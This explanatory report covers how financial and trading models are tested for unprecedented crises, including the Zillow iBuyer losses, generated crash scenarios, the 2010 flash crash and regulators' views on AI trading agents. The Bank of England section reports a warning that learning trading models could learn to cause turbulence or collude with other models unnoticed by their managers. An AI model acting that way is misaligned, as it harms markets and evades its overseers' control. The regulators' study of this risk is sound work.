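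Adverse selection, in which people are more likely to accept offers that are too generous, may have added to the loss. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it. Suppose half of all offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and sellers accept 15% of the high ones and 5% of the low ones. The overall acceptance rate is 10%, but three quarters of the homes the company buys are overpriced, and it overpays by 2.5% on average. A test on all homes would show no bias, because the bias appears only among accepted offers.

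This could use up Zillow's entire two-point margin. But sellers can turn down low offers in any quarter, so adverse selection alone does not explain why a large gain became a large loss within six months. The change in price growth better explains the timing of the loss, and the pace of buying explains much of its size.

### Why ordinary back-tests miss such failures

In a back-test, a tester runs a model on past data and compares its predictions with what happened. To keep the test fair, the tester holds some data out of training. The tester usually picks this data at random, but then it comes from the same period as the training data.

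Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans from each of ten years, with a default rate of 2% in nine of the years and 6% in a recession year, for an average of 2.4%. If a tester holds out a random tenth of the loans, a model that predicts a 2.4% default rate will look almost perfectly accurate, because the held-out loans also default at about that rate. If the tester holds out the recession year instead, a model trained on the other nine years will predict 200 defaults for a year that had 600.

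For house prices, a random split can be even more misleading. The training data may include the house next door, sold in the same month as the held-out house, so the model has already been trained on prices from that month. In real use, it has to predict prices for a future month. A realistic test of a six-month forecast should therefore use only sales recorded at least six months before each predicted sale.

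Holding out whole periods is the better test, but like the historical stress tests that banks use, it can only include crises on record. No earlier year in the Case-Shiller index had price growth as fast as in 2021. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reports that Barton told investors the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible". Similarly, a British lender that held out 2008 and 2009 would have tested its model on job losses, but not on payment holidays for a large share of its borrowers.

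To test conditions beyond those on record, a tester has to deliberately change how the inputs relate to the outcome. A lender could hide 80% of the missed payments in its old data, as in the example above, and measure how many defaults its model then misses. A home buyer could test a slowdown twice as sharp as the sharpest on record. The Federal Reserve's 2026 recession scenario does not change this relation for a lender, because its variables include unemployment but not whether the government will pay wages or lenders will suspend payments. A bank that feeds only those variables into its credit model changes the inputs but assumes that the old relation still holds.

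Testing before release will still miss some changes. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) argues that banks need more continuous monitoring and validation, because nobody could have forecast the pandemic downturn from economic data or historical predictors alone. But monitoring has to wait for outcomes, which take months to arrive for both loans and house sales. A firm can limit the damage by capping how much it lends or buys until enough outcomes are in. Zillow instead bought three homes for every one it sold in the third quarter of 2021.

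## Market crashes generated by machine-learning models

Trading firms also rely on back-tests, but they have few crises to include in them. A strategy tuned on those crises may fit their particular details. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 trading rules that have no real skill, each with a 50% chance of avoiding any given crash. If the record contains six crashes, about 16 of the rules will avoid all six by luck and look excellent in a back-test. Each still has a 50% chance of failing in the next crash.

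Some developers generate artificial price histories to get more crises to test on. If these histories vary the details of past crashes, a trading rule that depends on those details should fail. A more ambitious aim is to generate crashes that are worse than any on record or that happen in a different way.

### Resampling past returns

The simplest method, bootstrapping, needs no machine learning. The tester draws days at random from the record, putting each one back before the next draw, and joins their returns into a new history. According to *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026), this method is flexible and doesn't require the tester to specify a full probability distribution. Taking the returns of all assets from the same day preserves how they move together.

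However, a bootstrapped history never contains a daily loss larger than the worst on record. Between 1988 and 2007, the S&P 500 index of US shares never fell by more than 6.9% in a day. A tester who resampled those 20 years would never get a bigger daily fall, even in a million years of generated prices. The index then fell 9.0% on 15 October 2008 and 12.0% on 16 March 2020.

Resampling can produce record losses over longer periods, because it can put several of the worst days side by side. Five consecutive daily falls of 6.9%, for example, would add up to a 30% loss in a week. But drawing days independently makes such runs much too rare, since turbulent days in real markets tend to cluster. Testers therefore often draw blocks of consecutive days, which preserves the turbulence within each block but doesn't change the limit on daily losses.

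### Why a standard generative network misses the worst days

A neural network can produce returns that do not appear in the historical record. One common design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial price paths, and the discriminator classifies paths as real or artificial. Developers train the two in turns, so that the generator's paths become harder to distinguish from real ones.

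In a popular variant, the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), the discriminator measures roughly how much, on average, the generated returns would have to change to match the real ones. As Cont, Cucuringu and colleagues explain in *Tail-GAN* (2022), typical values dominate such measures, which may therefore fail to account for rare events.

Suppose generator A is correct except on one day in 1,000, when it produces a 5% loss instead of a 20% loss. Generator B makes every day's return 0.02 percentage points too low. The average error is 0.015 points for A and 0.02 for B, so training to minimise average error would favour A. But A understates the expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 1% of days, by 1.5 points, while B is wrong by only 0.02.

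### A score that depends on the tail

Cont and colleagues trained their generator, Tail-GAN, to reproduce value-at-risk and expected shortfall. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) notes that international bank rules have made expected shortfall the main measure of market risk.

Training requires a score that is lowest when an estimate is right. For an average, the squared error works, because the mean of a set of numbers minimises the average squared distance from them. No such score exists for expected shortfall alone. In 2016, however, the statisticians Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel published a family of scores that value-at-risk and expected shortfall minimise together. Tail-GAN uses one that Carlo Acerbi and Balazs Szekely had proposed in 2014:

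$$S(v,e,x)=\frac{W}{2}\left(1_{x\le v}-\alpha\right)\left(x^2-v^2\right)+1_{x\le v}\,e\,(v-x)+\alpha e\left(\frac{e}{2}-v\right)$$

Here x is the profit from a trading strategy, v is the estimated value-at-risk and e is the estimated expected shortfall. All three are negative for losses. The probability α is 5% in the main experiments. The term with the subscript x ≤ v equals 1 when x ≤ v and 0 otherwise. W is a constant that must be larger than the ratio of expected shortfall to value-at-risk.

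The derivatives of the average score show why it works:

$$\frac{\partial \bar S}{\partial v}=\left(P(x\le v)-\alpha\right)(e-Wv),\qquad \frac{\partial \bar S}{\partial e}=P(x\le v)\,v-E\left[x\,1_{x\le v}\right]+\alpha(e-v)$$

The derivative of the average score with respect to v is zero when the profit is v or lower with probability α, so v is the value-at-risk. With that v, the derivative with respect to e is zero when e is the average profit in those cases, which is the expected shortfall. If v is correct, the average score exceeds its minimum by α/2 times the squared error in e. Ordinary days affect the score only if they change v or e.

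Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator turns random numbers into price paths for several assets.
2. A program applies a fixed set of benchmark strategies to each path and records their profits and losses.
3. For each strategy, the discriminator estimates value-at-risk and expected shortfall from a batch of these results.
4. The program scores the estimates against the strategy's results on real prices.
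5. The generator changes to lower this score. The discriminator also learns from real results, so that its estimates become accurate.

The benchmarks include buy-and-hold portfolios, which show how the assets move together. These portfolios' profits depend only on the first and last prices, so the benchmarks also include strategies that trade in between. Trend-following strategies buy what has been rising, and mean-reversion strategies bet that prices will return to their recent average.

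### How Tail-GAN performed

Cont and colleagues first used simulated data from five statistical models whose true risks they could calculate. They then used prices of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. Each scenario covered 15 minutes, with a price every nine seconds. They trained the generator on 6,300 overlapping scenarios from November 2019 and tested it on the first week of December.

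The table gives the average relative error in value-at-risk and expected shortfall across the benchmark strategies. For example, a 10% error means an estimated loss of 1.8% or 2.2% when the real figure is 2%.

| Method | Simulated data | Market data |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error, the practical minimum | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Historical simulation (past figures used unchanged) | 3.4% | 10.4% |
| Tail-GAN | 4.6% | 10.1% |
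| WGAN | 21.3% | 26.9% |
| Tail-GAN trained only on buy-and-hold portfolios of several assets | 86.7% | 75.8% |
| Tail-GAN trained only on holding single assets | 83.3% | 112.8% |

Tail-GAN was much more accurate than WGAN, which reproduced most of the market results well but usually understated the largest losses. The choice of benchmark strategies mattered even more. Versions of Tail-GAN trained without strategies that trade during the period had errors over 75%, partly because the test included types of strategy they had never trained on. The full version trained on the same types it was tested on, so its 10.1% error is weak evidence of how it would perform on others, such as selling options.

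On market data, Tail-GAN did not measure risk noticeably better than historical simulation. In a test with 20 stocks, the best version of Tail-GAN had an error of 25.6% and historical simulation had an error of 25.9%, a difference far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Tail-GAN's advantage is that it produces new price paths on which to test a strategy.

These experiments also provide little evidence about crashes. The data cover 10 a.m. to 3.30 p.m., which is 22 quarter-hours, so a loss in the worst 5% occurs about once a day. November 2019 had no financial crisis. Cont and colleagues report that Tail-GAN matched the data on single-asset portfolios at probabilities above 1%, a range that excludes the events that ruin trading firms.

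A generator can get a perfect score without reproducing the worst loss. The portfolio from the start of this report lost between 11 and 82 million dollars on each of its ten worst days, for an expected shortfall of 20 million. A generator that produced ten losses of exactly 20 million would have the same value-at-risk and expected shortfall, and so the same score, but would never produce a loss of 82 million.

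### Generators from 2025 and 2026

Tail-GAN produces the same mix of scenarios whether markets are calm or already falling. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) presents a method whose scenarios depend on current conditions. To rely less on a fixed list of benchmarks, the method also searches during training for strategies that expose the generator's errors.

Other developers use diffusion models. To train one, they add random noise to real return histories in many small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps. The network can then turn fresh noise into a new history. These models are common in image generation, but their use in finance is still new, according to *Diffusion Models in Finance* (2026).

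*Diffusion Generative Models Meet Compressed Sensing, with Applications to Imaging and Finance* (2025) applies a diffusion model to the US economy. It first reduces 126 economic series to six factors that account for over 90% of their variation. The model then generates new paths for the six factors, and a regression converts them into returns on ten large stocks. The paper reports that the largest generated portfolio losses are close to historical ones. *SBBTS* (2026) checks another type of generator by comparing the value-at-risk and expected shortfall of its output, at the 5% and 1% levels, with those of real data.

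Such checks can detect a generator whose crashes are too mild. But a generator that only resampled past data would pass them, and one that correctly produced crashes worse than any in the past might fail.

### Training trading and hedging models on generated crises

As with generated traffic, testers can check whether a model does better on real data after training on generated data. *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate crashes of adjustable intensity. A portfolio-management program trained on these crashes and was then tested on real prices, including those of the 2025 tariff crisis. The paper reports better results, but it also lists 2025 among the periods whose patterns the system uses. If the generator's training data included that crisis, the test shows only that the program can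 handle a crash similar to ones it has trained on.

Researchers have also tested hedging models. A bank that sells an option can offset part of the risk by trading the underlying share, and in "deep hedging" a neural network decides how much of the share to hold at each step. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) found that small changes in the distribution of prices made standard hedging networks perform significantly worse. They then trained networks on deliberately unfavourable changes, much as adversarial driving tests use traffic chosen to make a car crash. These networks consistently did better than standard ones on new data.

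*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) tests the same idea on real market changes. For five large US companies, it fits separate price models to data from 2008–2019, 2020–2023 and 2024–2025, then uses the simulated prices for training, validation and testing respectively. In the test, the paper's method, which combines two kinds of adversarial change, had lower risk than methods with only one kind. This held for every company and both ways of training, though the gains varied between companies.

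This is good evidence that adversarial training helps hedging networks when markets change. It doesn't show how they would perform in an unprecedented crash, because the test period had milder falls than the two earlier periods.

### Extreme value theory

Statisticians have an older way to estimate losses beyond the record. Extreme value theory (EVT) shows that, for most common distributions, losses above a high enough threshold roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

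$$P(\text{loss}>u+y \mid \text{loss}>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here u is the threshold, y is the amount by which a loss exceeds it, σ sets the scale of these excesses, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. The larger ξ is, the more slowly the probability of very large losses declines. The tester fits σ and ξ to the recorded losses above u and extends the curve beyond them. If losses pass the threshold m times in a period on average, the loss that they exceed once per period on average is

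$$u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(m^{\xi}-1\right)$$

Suppose a portfolio loses more than 3% on one trading day in 100, or 2.5 times a year, and the average loss on those days is 4.25%. Two testers fit the distribution to the same losses. One gets ξ = 0.2 with σ = 1%, and the other gets ξ = 0.4 with σ = 0.75%. Both curves match the 4.25% average exactly.

| Daily loss exceeded once in | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.4 |
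|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 10 years | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| 100 years | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| 1,000 years | 21.9% | 44.0% |

The testers give nearly the same estimates for losses that occur once a decade or more often. Their estimates of a once-in-a-century loss differ by five percentage points, enough that a fund with capital worth 15% of its investments would survive under one estimate but not the other.

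More data from the same period can't settle the disagreement. Thirty years contain about 75 losses above the threshold, which give ξ a standard error of roughly 0.15 even if all 75 are independent, so an estimate of 0.3 is compatible with true values of both 0.2 and 0.4. The tester could lower the threshold to include more losses, but the theory fits ordinary losses less well. *Generative Adversarial Regression* similarly criticizes GANs built on EVT because their performance can depend on an accurate estimate of the tail's shape.

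Extreme value theory (EVT) corrects a weakness of ordinary generators. Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the network's output grows at most in proportion to its input. If the random input follows a normal distribution, the probability of larger and larger generated losses eventually falls about as fast as in a normal distribution, which is much faster than in real markets. *Tail-GAN: Simulation of extreme events with ReLU neural networks*, a separate paper that shares the name, addresses this by building EVT into the generator. Bhatia, Jain and Hooi's *ExGAN* also combines a GAN with EVT to generate extreme samples.

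When there are many assets, some recent methods use a neural network to learn which assets tend to suffer extreme losses together, and a fitted tail model to determine how large the losses are. This is a principled way to generate losses larger than any on record, but their size still depends on an estimated parameter such as ξ.

### What past prices can reveal about unseen crises

A generator trained only on past prices can recombine parts of the record, for example by making a crash last longer or starting it from a different level of interest rates. For scenarios further from the data, its output depends on its developers' assumptions, such as the type of network or the formula for the tail.

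Relationships between assets are especially hard to extrapolate. For most of the two decades before 2022, US government bonds tended to rise when shares fell, so a generator trained on that period would mostly produce crashes in which bonds protect investors. But in 2022, when inflation was high and interest rates rose, US shares lost about 18% and investment-grade bonds about 13%. Training on older data would have helped, because shares and bonds often fell together in the 1970s.

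Other events are impossible under the generator's own design. Many market models generate logarithmic returns, which can bring a price close to zero but never below it. Such a model could never produce the negative oil price of April 2020. Waymo's World Model could learn about tornadoes from other people's videos, and developers of a market generator could similarly add data from crises in other countries. But no data exist for a kind of crisis that has not happened anywhere.

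In *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025) make the more general objection that generating more data does not remove the error that comes from a small original sample, just as running more simulations does not fix a traffic model that leaves out loose trailers.

For example, suppose the true average loss on the worst 1% of days is 5%, but the generator has learned a distribution in which the average loss on those days is 4%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. From ten generated bad days, the tester gets a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8% to 5.2%, which includes the true 5%. With 10,000, the interval narrows to 3.96% to 4.04%, so the tester is more confident in a wrong estimate.

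Cont and colleagues, who developed Tail-GAN, argue that it does not just copy its training data, because any scenarios with the right tail risk score well. To test this, they trained a generator with the same score but no discriminator. On simulated data, the gap between that generator's performance on the training sample and on the true distribution was about twice as large as Tail-GAN's. This shows that Tail-GAN is better at inferring the distribution behind a sample, but the test used the same distribution as the training sample, and a new kind of crisis would come from a different one.

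*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) claims that its method can represent events too rare to appear in the data. The method pushes observed samples to more extreme levels while preserving the combinations of factors that drive large losses. With n observations, it can reach probabilities of about 1/n^k, where k is greater than 1. For example, if n is 7,500 and k is 1.5, it can represent an event that occurs on one trading day in 650,000, or about once in 2,600 years.

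Such extrapolation can be mathematically sound, but it assumes that the largest losses arise from the same combinations as the large losses already seen, and that markets keep behaving the same way. The second assumption is hard to believe over 50 years, let alone 2,600. The method is better suited to estimating how bad a familiar type of crisis could get than to finding an unfamiliar one.

### Validating generated crises

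Testers have good methods for checking moderately rare losses. In 1995 Paul Kupiec proposed a test that counts how often real losses exceed a model's value-at-risk. If the model puts the chance of such a loss at 5%, a tester expects about 50 in 1,000 independent trials and can reject the model if there are 65 or more. In repeated trials on simulated data, this test rejected Tail-GAN's estimates 17% of the time, historical simulation's 18% and WGAN's 45%.

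Counting past losses is almost useless for testing a generator's estimate that a loss happens once a century. If the estimate is right, the chance of seeing no such loss in 30 years is 74%. If the loss really happens once every 30 years on average, the chance is still 37%. Thirty years without the loss is therefore only twice as likely if the estimate is correct as if it understates the risk more than threefold.

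As with loans, a tester can instead hold out a whole crisis, for example by training the generator on prices up to 2007 and checking whether it produces anything like 2008. This is a fair test of novelty, but the historical record contains only a few crises to use. Developers also know what happened in 2008 and may adjust the generator until it passes.

Cetingoz and Lehalle find that current practice is often much weaker than this. Researchers typically check that generated prices resemble the training data and share a few known features of real prices, often without testing on later data. They suggest retraining a generator on its own output. If it can't recover its own patterns, it probably didn't recover those of the real market. This test can identify a bad generator, but passing it doesn't show that a generator is right about unseen crises.

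Another proposal is to judge a generator by how well it serves its intended use. *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism* (2026) compares the risk of hedging strategies in generated and real markets, and argues that realistic prices alone do not ensure good hedging. Cont and colleagues likewise think that developers should choose the training goal and validation test together, with a specific purpose in mind. Cetingoz and Lehalle question this approach because developers who know a task well enough to design a generator for it may also know enough to write an ordinary simulation, whose assumptions are easier to inspect.

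A firm setting aside capital for a once-in-a-century loss needs an estimate of how likely that loss is, and nobody can currently validate such an estimate. Developers can still use generated market crashes, like simulated car crashes, to find weaknesses, such as a trading strategy's reliance on bonds rising when shares fall. But the generated prices do not respond to the strategy's own trades, whereas heavy selling in a real crash pushes prices down further.

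## Trading algorithms that react to one another

Recorded prices, like most generated ones, cannot respond to the system under test. In a back-test on the prices of March 2020, a program can sell a billion dollars of shares, and the next price will be the same as if it had sold nothing. This is harmless for a small investor, whose orders hardly move the market. But a large fund, or many funds with similar programs, would have pushed prices down further by selling. The back-test leaves out this effect and tests only how the program copes with a fall that others caused.

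### How a 1% fall can grow

Suppose a fund owns $1 billion of shares and has borrowed $800 million to buy them, so its own capital is $200 million. Its rules keep its holdings at five times its capital. If shares fall by 1%, the holdings are worth $990 million and the capital shrinks to $190 million. The fund may now hold only 5 × $190 million = $950 million, so it has to sell $40 million of shares.

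Suppose also that every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.25%. The fund's sales then cause a further fall of 0.1%. If five such funds hold the same shares, they sell $200 million and the further fall is 0.5%. That fall forces them to sell again, which lowers the price by another 0.25%, and so on. If r is the further fall that follows each fall of 1%, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r} \quad \text{when } r < 1$$

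With five funds, r is 0.5 and the total fall is 2%. If r is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before it, so the total has no limit.

| Number of funds | Sales after a 1% fall | r | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 5 | $200 million | 0.5 | 2% |
| 8 | $320 million | 0.8 | 5% |
| 12 | $480 million | 1.2 | 26% after ten rounds, and still growing |

The table adds the percentages and ignores how the funds' holdings shrink, so the last row is only a rough guide. But it shows why a fund can't find the problem by testing its own algorithm in isolation. Each of the 12 funds would see a 1% fall in a replay, or 1.1% if its testers allowed for its own effect on the price. To predict the crash, the testers would have to know what the other 11 funds would do.

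The value of r depends on buyers as well as sellers. If buyers become scarce, so that $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.6% instead of 0.25%, r for the five funds rises from 0.5 to 1.2. The same funds with the same rules can therefore be fairly harmless in a calm market but cause a crash when there are few buyers. In practice the loop stops when low prices attract buyers, the funds have nothing left to sell, or the exchange halts trading.

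The speed of selling matters too, because buyers need time to arrive. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) compares two waves of selling in UK government bonds. In the spring of 2026, after conflict broke out in the Middle East, hedge funds sold about twice as much as pension funds and insurers had sold in the crisis of autumn 2022. The market coped in 2026, when the selling took a month, but seized up in 2022, when it took a week. The comparison is imperfect, because the bonds sold in 2022 were more sensitive to interest rates and the market had become more resilient by 2026. Still, a test that specifies how much traders sell also has to specify how fast they sell.

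### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% that day fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), explained the crash in a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

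In their account, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index, and the company was selling to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of trading volume requires total trading of about 833,000 contracts. That takes more than four and a half hours if the market trades 3,000 contracts a minute, but only about 20 minutes if it trades 42,000. The company's program took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which took account of price and time as well as volume, had taken more than five hours.

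Much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Hardly anyone new wanted to buy, although high volume normally suggests plenty of buyers. The trading still raised the volume, so the program sold faster. A back-test would have missed this because recorded volume is fixed.

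Meanwhile, other buyers withdrew. Orders to buy the E-mini fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The price dropped about 3% in four minutes and another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading individual shares when they detected such large price changes. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, since its data might have been wrong, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers or sellers. Orders then matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, some as low as one cent and others as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

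### The dispute over what caused it

CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, objected that the company's order was a small share of the day's trading. The regulators' own figures also complicate their account, because the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and sold more than half of its total while prices were recovering. Selling at 9% of volume was therefore not enough to cause a crash on its own. It may have mattered only while there were few buyers.

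In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual accounts for the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These firms may well have worsened the crash with their ordinary strategies, so a tester looking for programs that behaved strangely under stress would have found nothing wrong with theirs.

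In 2015, US prosecutors charged a different trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing, and with contributing to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. But Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded in a 2017 reconstruction that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash. They attributed it to market conditions that day combined with the way the large order was executed, which is fairly close to the regulators' account.

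Each explanation in the dispute leads to a different test scenario. If the large order was the cause, a tester would vary its size and speed. If the lack of buyers mattered more, the tester would run an ordinary order in markets with fewer and fewer buyers. The loop calculation suggests combining the two tests, because r depends on sales multiplied by their effect on the price.

### What European rules make traders test

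The European Union's main rule on testing such systems is Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018. Under Article 10, firms that trade by algorithm must test every year that their systems can withstand increased order flows or market stresses. The article specifies two tests:

1. A message test uses twice the highest number of messages that the firm sent and received in the previous six months.
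2. A volume test uses twice the firm's highest trading volume in the same period.

For example, a firm whose busiest day had 3 million messages and €400 million of trades would test its systems with 6 million messages and €800 million of trades. These load tests can reveal software that slows down, loses orders or uses old prices when it is busy. Such faults can do harm, and late or doubtful data were among the reasons firms stopped trading in the flash crash.

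However, neither test requires the simulated market to respond to what the firm does. The sell program of 2010 could have passed both. Given twice the usual volume, it would have calculated 9% of it correctly and sold twice as fast, as its designers intended. A firm could also pass even if 11 competitors used an identical strategy.

Other articles of the regulation address interaction between algorithms more directly. Article 5 requires a firm's testing methods to ensure that its algorithms do not contribute to disorderly trading and that they keep working in stressed markets. Article 12 requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, and Article 15 requires limits on the price and size of orders. A price limit might well have slowed the 2010 program. But the regulation sets no numerical requirement for testing interaction, although it sets one for load. Firms would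 struggle to test interaction anyway, because their competitors keep their strategies secret.

Britain carried the regulation into its own law when it left the EU. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has since published examples of good and poor practice with AI, drawn from firms' own testing. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA said in October 2026 that firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. It also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. By comparing reports from many firms, the FCA could find that their systems had all reacted to the same event in the same way, which no firm could see in its own records.

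### The Bank of England's concern about AI traders

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) describes how AI could make such loops more likely. If many firms use the same few models or datasets, or separately arrive at similar designs, they may hold similar positions and sell together in a crisis. In the example, more funds would share the same r.

The Bank also warned that a trading model that learns from its results might learn that turbulent markets are more profitable, and then trade in ways that cause turbulence. It could do this, or learn to collude with other models, without its managers intending it or noticing. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, raised the risk of collusion again in November 2026, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

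AI might instead help funds manage their borrowing better, so that a fall in prices forces fewer of them to sell. It might also let investment managers tailor portfolios more closely to each client, which would make positions less alike. The Bank considers both possible and the overall effect uncertain.

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach and recommended AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its tests of cyber security and operations. For trading, she said the Bank was instead working with other countries' authorities on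 simulations to find the conditions under which AI traders might herd (all buy or sell together) and so make a crisis worse. The work could also explore whether different goals for the traders would reduce the danger.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched Project Logos in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. According to BIS's summary, they also plan to examine what makes the decisions alike, whether the models amplify a crisis and which interventions help. BIS lists the project as ongoing.

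The Bank has some time to do this work. Its July report found that trading firms use the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and seldom let them trade by themselves. But the report warned that firms may rely on the systems more directly if they start to beat traditional models in tests. Firms would have good reason to do so, since an ordinary back-test would show the higher profit but not the added risk to the market.

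In a speech on 30 June, the Bank of England's Breeden said, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Seers, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). She also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything such agents do. People approving the agents' actions would have to be very quick to stop a loop that runs its course in four minutes.

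In October the Bank and the FCA published a survey of AI in finance. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all uses in finance, so they do not show how many agents trade. In its November report, the Bank's committee judged that firms still made limited use of agents in the most important financial functions, but it called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

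### Do language models follow the herd?

In a Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested language models as traders, using an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had earlier run with finance professionals.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one after another. Each sees the earlier trades and the current price, and receives a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. The trader then buys, sells or does nothing.

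Suppose the first two traders buy, which suggests that both received good signals. The probability that the asset is worth 100 is then

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} = 0.84$$

so the price rises to about 84. The third trader receives a bad signal. It cancels out one of the good ones, which leaves an estimate of 70. Since the price is 84, the trader should sell. A trader who buys because the others did is herding and can expect to lose money.

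Hansen and Lee found that the language models relied mainly on their own signals and herded less than people. The models made the rational choice more often than the professionals, who made it only about half the time, but the size of the gap varied widely between models. On this evidence, traders who took advice from such models might cause fewer bubbles.

But herding can also be rational. Suppose the asset is usually worth 50, with only a 15% chance that something has happened to make it worth 0 or 100. The traders know whether it has, but whoever sets the price does not. If nothing has happened, people buy and sell at random, so two purchases in a row are only weak evidence of good news and the price rises to just 56. The third trader has received a bad signal but knows that the signals are real, so still estimates the value at 70 and should buy.

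When Hansen and Lee explicitly told the models to maximise profit, the models herded when it was profitable. Any bank would want a trading system to maximise profit, so these instructions may be closer to real use than the original ones. A tester who used only the original instructions could have concluded that the models seldom herd. Other variations showed that the models had also picked up some human biases.

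The experiment has no borrowing and no forced sales, and the traders act one at a time. It therefore tests how models interpret other people's trades, but not whether they would cause a crash. A fund that must sell $40 million of shares to stay within its borrowing limit will sell them however rational its model is.

### A simulated run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a paper by Kartik Anand, Sophia Kazinnik and colleagues for the European Central Bank, tests AI agents in conditions closer to a crash. The agents decide whether to stay in a mutual fund or withdraw their money while others may be withdrawing too, according to Mint's *Recall Black Monday*.

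An invented fund shows why this is hard. Each investor has one dollar in it and can withdraw the full dollar today. The fund has to sell assets at a 20% discount to pay them, so every dollar withdrawn uses up $1.25 of assets. The assets that remain will grow by 5%. If a share x of the investors leaves, each one who stays gets

$$1.05 \times \frac{1-1.25x}{1-x}$$

dollars. This equals one dollar when x is 16%. An investor who expects fewer than 16% to leave should stay, and one who expects more should leave. Both "everyone stays" and "everyone leaves" are therefore stable outcomes, even though the assets are the same in each.

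Anand and colleagues tried two kinds of agent. One kind used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, and learned only by trial and error. These agents tended to either all stay in the fund or all leave, and they sometimes left even when the fund's condition did not justify it. One possible explanation is that an agent that leaves does not find out what it would have earned by staying, so an early bad experience can permanently deter it from staying.

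The other agents were language models, which reasoned more like a textbook investor. They did not panic without cause, but they formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Some stayed and some left, and the total withdrawn was hard to predict. In the invented fund, each remaining investor would get $1.02 if 10% left, but only 94 cents if 30% left.

A regulator would prepare for rare but complete runs after simulating this fund with Q-learning agents, but for frequent partial withdrawals after simulating it with language models. Neither result is a forecast, because real investors will use a mix of systems and many will decide for themselves.

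### How the tester's choices shape the result

The designer of a simulated market also chooses its traders' strategies. In Lopez-Lira's (2025) market, each trader is a language model whose instructions assign it a role. Value investors buy when a share looks cheap, momentum traders follow the trend, contrarians bet against it, and market makers continuously offer to buy and sell. Lopez-Lira found that the models kept to their roles and that the market could produce bubbles like those in real markets.

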